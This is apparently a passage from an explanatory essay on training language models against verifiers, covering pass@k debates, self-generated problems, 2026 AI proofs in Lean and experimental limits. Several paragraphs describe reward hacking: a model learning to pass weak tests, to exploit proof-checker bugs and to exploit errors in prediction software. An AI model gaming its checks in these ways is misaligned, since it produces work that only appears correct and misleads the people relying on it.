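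Training also reinforces answers that exploit a verifier's systematic mistakes. If a test for a sorting program checks only that the output has the right length, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass every time, and training will make the model produce such programs more often. This is why the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the verifier sets the limit on what such training can achieve.

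Even a perfect proof checker checks only the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about the proof language Lean, shows a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

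A model can also act as its own verifier if it judges answers better than it writes them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's average score when it keeps only the answers it rates highly. An adjusted version of the gap grew with pretraining compute. But there was little or no gap on trivia questions, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Repeating the process stopped helping after two or three rounds, as the model's answers became less varied.

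### Creating ability or bringing it out

Researchers disagree about whether this loop teaches a model new abilities or only elicits ones it already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right.

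With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they were trained from. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one comparison, the researchers gave a base model and its trained version 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. The base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

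Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was already present in the base model, and that training narrowed the range of approaches it tried. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, however, let a model solve new problems.

This test can count lucky guesses as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to any given problem about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems, and for most of them found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. But the crossover still depends partly on whether a solution must have sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*,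 Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to judge both, and a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts.

Other evidence for elicitation doesn't depend on pass@k. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. The researchers found that the model had started to reason in code more often, a habit from pretraining that suited these problems. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, so results on Qwen alone are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does in general.

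Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open recipes for post-training, defends a broader version of this view in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). He compares post-training to a Formula 1 team starting the season with a car and spending the year improving everything around the engine. He argues that most of the potential is in the pretrained model, but that getting it out can take a lot of work and produce large gains. He rejects the stronger claim that post-training changes only a model's style.

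The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly argue that the training in their study was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They also periodically reset part of the training process to keep the model from settling on a few approaches. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics, where it was already strong, the results looked more like those of Yue and colleagues.

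These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a base model can in principle produce any proof, but it may need too many attempts for this to be useful. Suppose a problem needs five steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right once in a thousand tries. It would solve the whole problem once in 10^15 attempts, which in practice is never. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to one half, the model will solve the whole problem once in 32 attempts. The training only elicited steps that the base model could already produce, but the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before.

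In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that supports this account. They taught a model some invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, then rewarded it for working out combinations of two. The model also became better at combinations of three or more, which it had never practised. A model rewarded only on single functions did not improve at these longer combinations. This is encouraging for getting models to join separate facts, but the functions were simple and the model knew them very well.

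### Problems that a model sets itself

The loop also needs a supply of problems. In most experiments people wrote them, along with the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *Absolute Zero*. Their model proposes short Python programs with inputs, and Python runs them to find the outputs. This gives three kinds of problem:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
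- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

The same model proposes problems and then tries to solve them. It also gets a reward for each problem it proposes, equal to one minus its average success rate on that problem. A problem it solves a quarter of the time gets a reward of 0.75, and one it solves three-quarters of the time gets 0.25. A problem it always solves gets zero, but so does one it never solves, so the reward favors problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

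The process began with a single program that returns its input. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model scored 5 percentage points higher on code and 15 points higher on mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics problems. It slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter version improved by 5.7 points overall, and the 14-billion-parameter version improved by 13.2.

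"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens of text and code. Without that earlier training, it could not have written a working program. The larger gain in mathematics also suggests that this stage elicited ability the model already had, because Qwen models readily improve even with random rewards. Still, the method comes close to extracting ability from a fixed body of text, since the Python interpreter adds no facts about the world.

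### Mathematics and physics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that the model tried. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of everything it tried, and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much theory. Most of the rest are general proofs.

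This did not take an enormous search for each problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

One exception to the usual procedure is a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they could lie.

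Only part of this output was checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

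Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

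This approach depends on the checkers being correct, so they need to be checked too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that people found in Lean's checkers during 2026 with the help of AI. A model under pressure to produce a proof could in principle exploit such a bug, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. This checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

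The Riemann Hypothesis proof shows how much the existing literature implied. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. The proof has been verified, but nobody understands it yet because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Theoretical physics also has many questions that calculation can answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 well-defined, unpublished research calculations. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. An answer key with mistakes is a faulty verifier, and training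 on it would have taught the model to repeat its errors.

None of these results comes from training data alone, because the companies use expert data in post-training and people picked the open problems. For the Riemann hypothesis, Torres reports months of repeated work guided by an expert, so part of the credit belongs to Alpöge's judgement about what to try. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 depended much less on people, though it had an existing human proof to follow. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote the whole Lean proof in eleven days, and that people added no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

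So the results are strong evidence that published mathematics implied far more than anyone had drawn from it, but weaker evidence that a learner could have extracted it from the text without help. *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it trained the model, and argues that the system might have no ability outside fields where a program can check the answers. Because of the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including AI research, in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His conclusion is more alarming than Marcus's, but both link the success to the availability of a test.

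### When the test is an experiment

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins to bind to chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates. About 11% of the designs bound in laboratory tests, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

An 11% chance of success per design is an excellent starting point for the loop. If the designs succeeded independently, a batch of 20 would include at least one that binds about 90% of the time. But checking each design requires somebody to make the protein and measure it. Binding is also the easiest test. A protein that binds its target may still be toxic or fail to help a patient, and finding that out takes months or years.

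Software can predict some experimental results, so researchers can discard the worst designs without testing them. But the software learned from earlier measurements, so it is least reliable for designs unlike any that people have tested. A model trained to score well on these predictions will learn to exploit their errors, just as it would learn to exploit a poor test suite.

Some scientists already report coming up with hypotheses faster than they can test them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. These are the researchers' own impressions, but experiments should limit the pace of research more as AI speeds up the thinking. If a project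 takes ten weeks of thinking and ten weeks of experiments, an AI that does all the thinking instantly only halves the total.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, see such limits as a reason to change how AI learns. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. They want agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from what happens. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Rewards would come from such measurements instead of a person's opinion, because someone who judges advice before it is tried can only guess whether it will work.

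They also argue that a model trained to reason like people of an earlier century would learn that century's mistaken physics, and might never correct it by debating with itself in the same terms. To overturn a theory, the model would have to make predictions and test them with experiments.

That argument holds for measurements but is weaker for theorems. Silver and Sutton include new theorems among the insights that existing human data can't capture, but if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, the axioms and results in the mathematical literature already imply it. They could reply that a model learns from experience when it tests proofs with a checker. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. But the checker is itself a computation, so this kind of experience can't reveal an electron's mass.

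The best answer to Silver and Sutton is that learning by trial and error requires some chance of success at the start. AlphaZero could learn chess from nothing because even random moves sometimes end in checkmate, but random characters practically never form a proof, a working program or a useful protein. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to Sutton, the researcher Andrej Karpathy describes pretraining as a crude stand-in for evolution, one way to give a learner enough ability for reinforcement learning to begin. AlphaProof itself started from a pretrained language model. Human text also contains the results of many experiments, which a model need not run again.

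This answer makes experience a supplement to text. Silver and Sutton could largely accept that, since they expect learning from experience to start with human data and then outgrow it. How fast it can do so depends on the field. A model can make a thousand attempts at a short proof in an afternoon. A thousand trials like the one of fish oil, with six weeks of treatment each, would take 115 years if run one after another, and running them all at once would require 32,000 patients.
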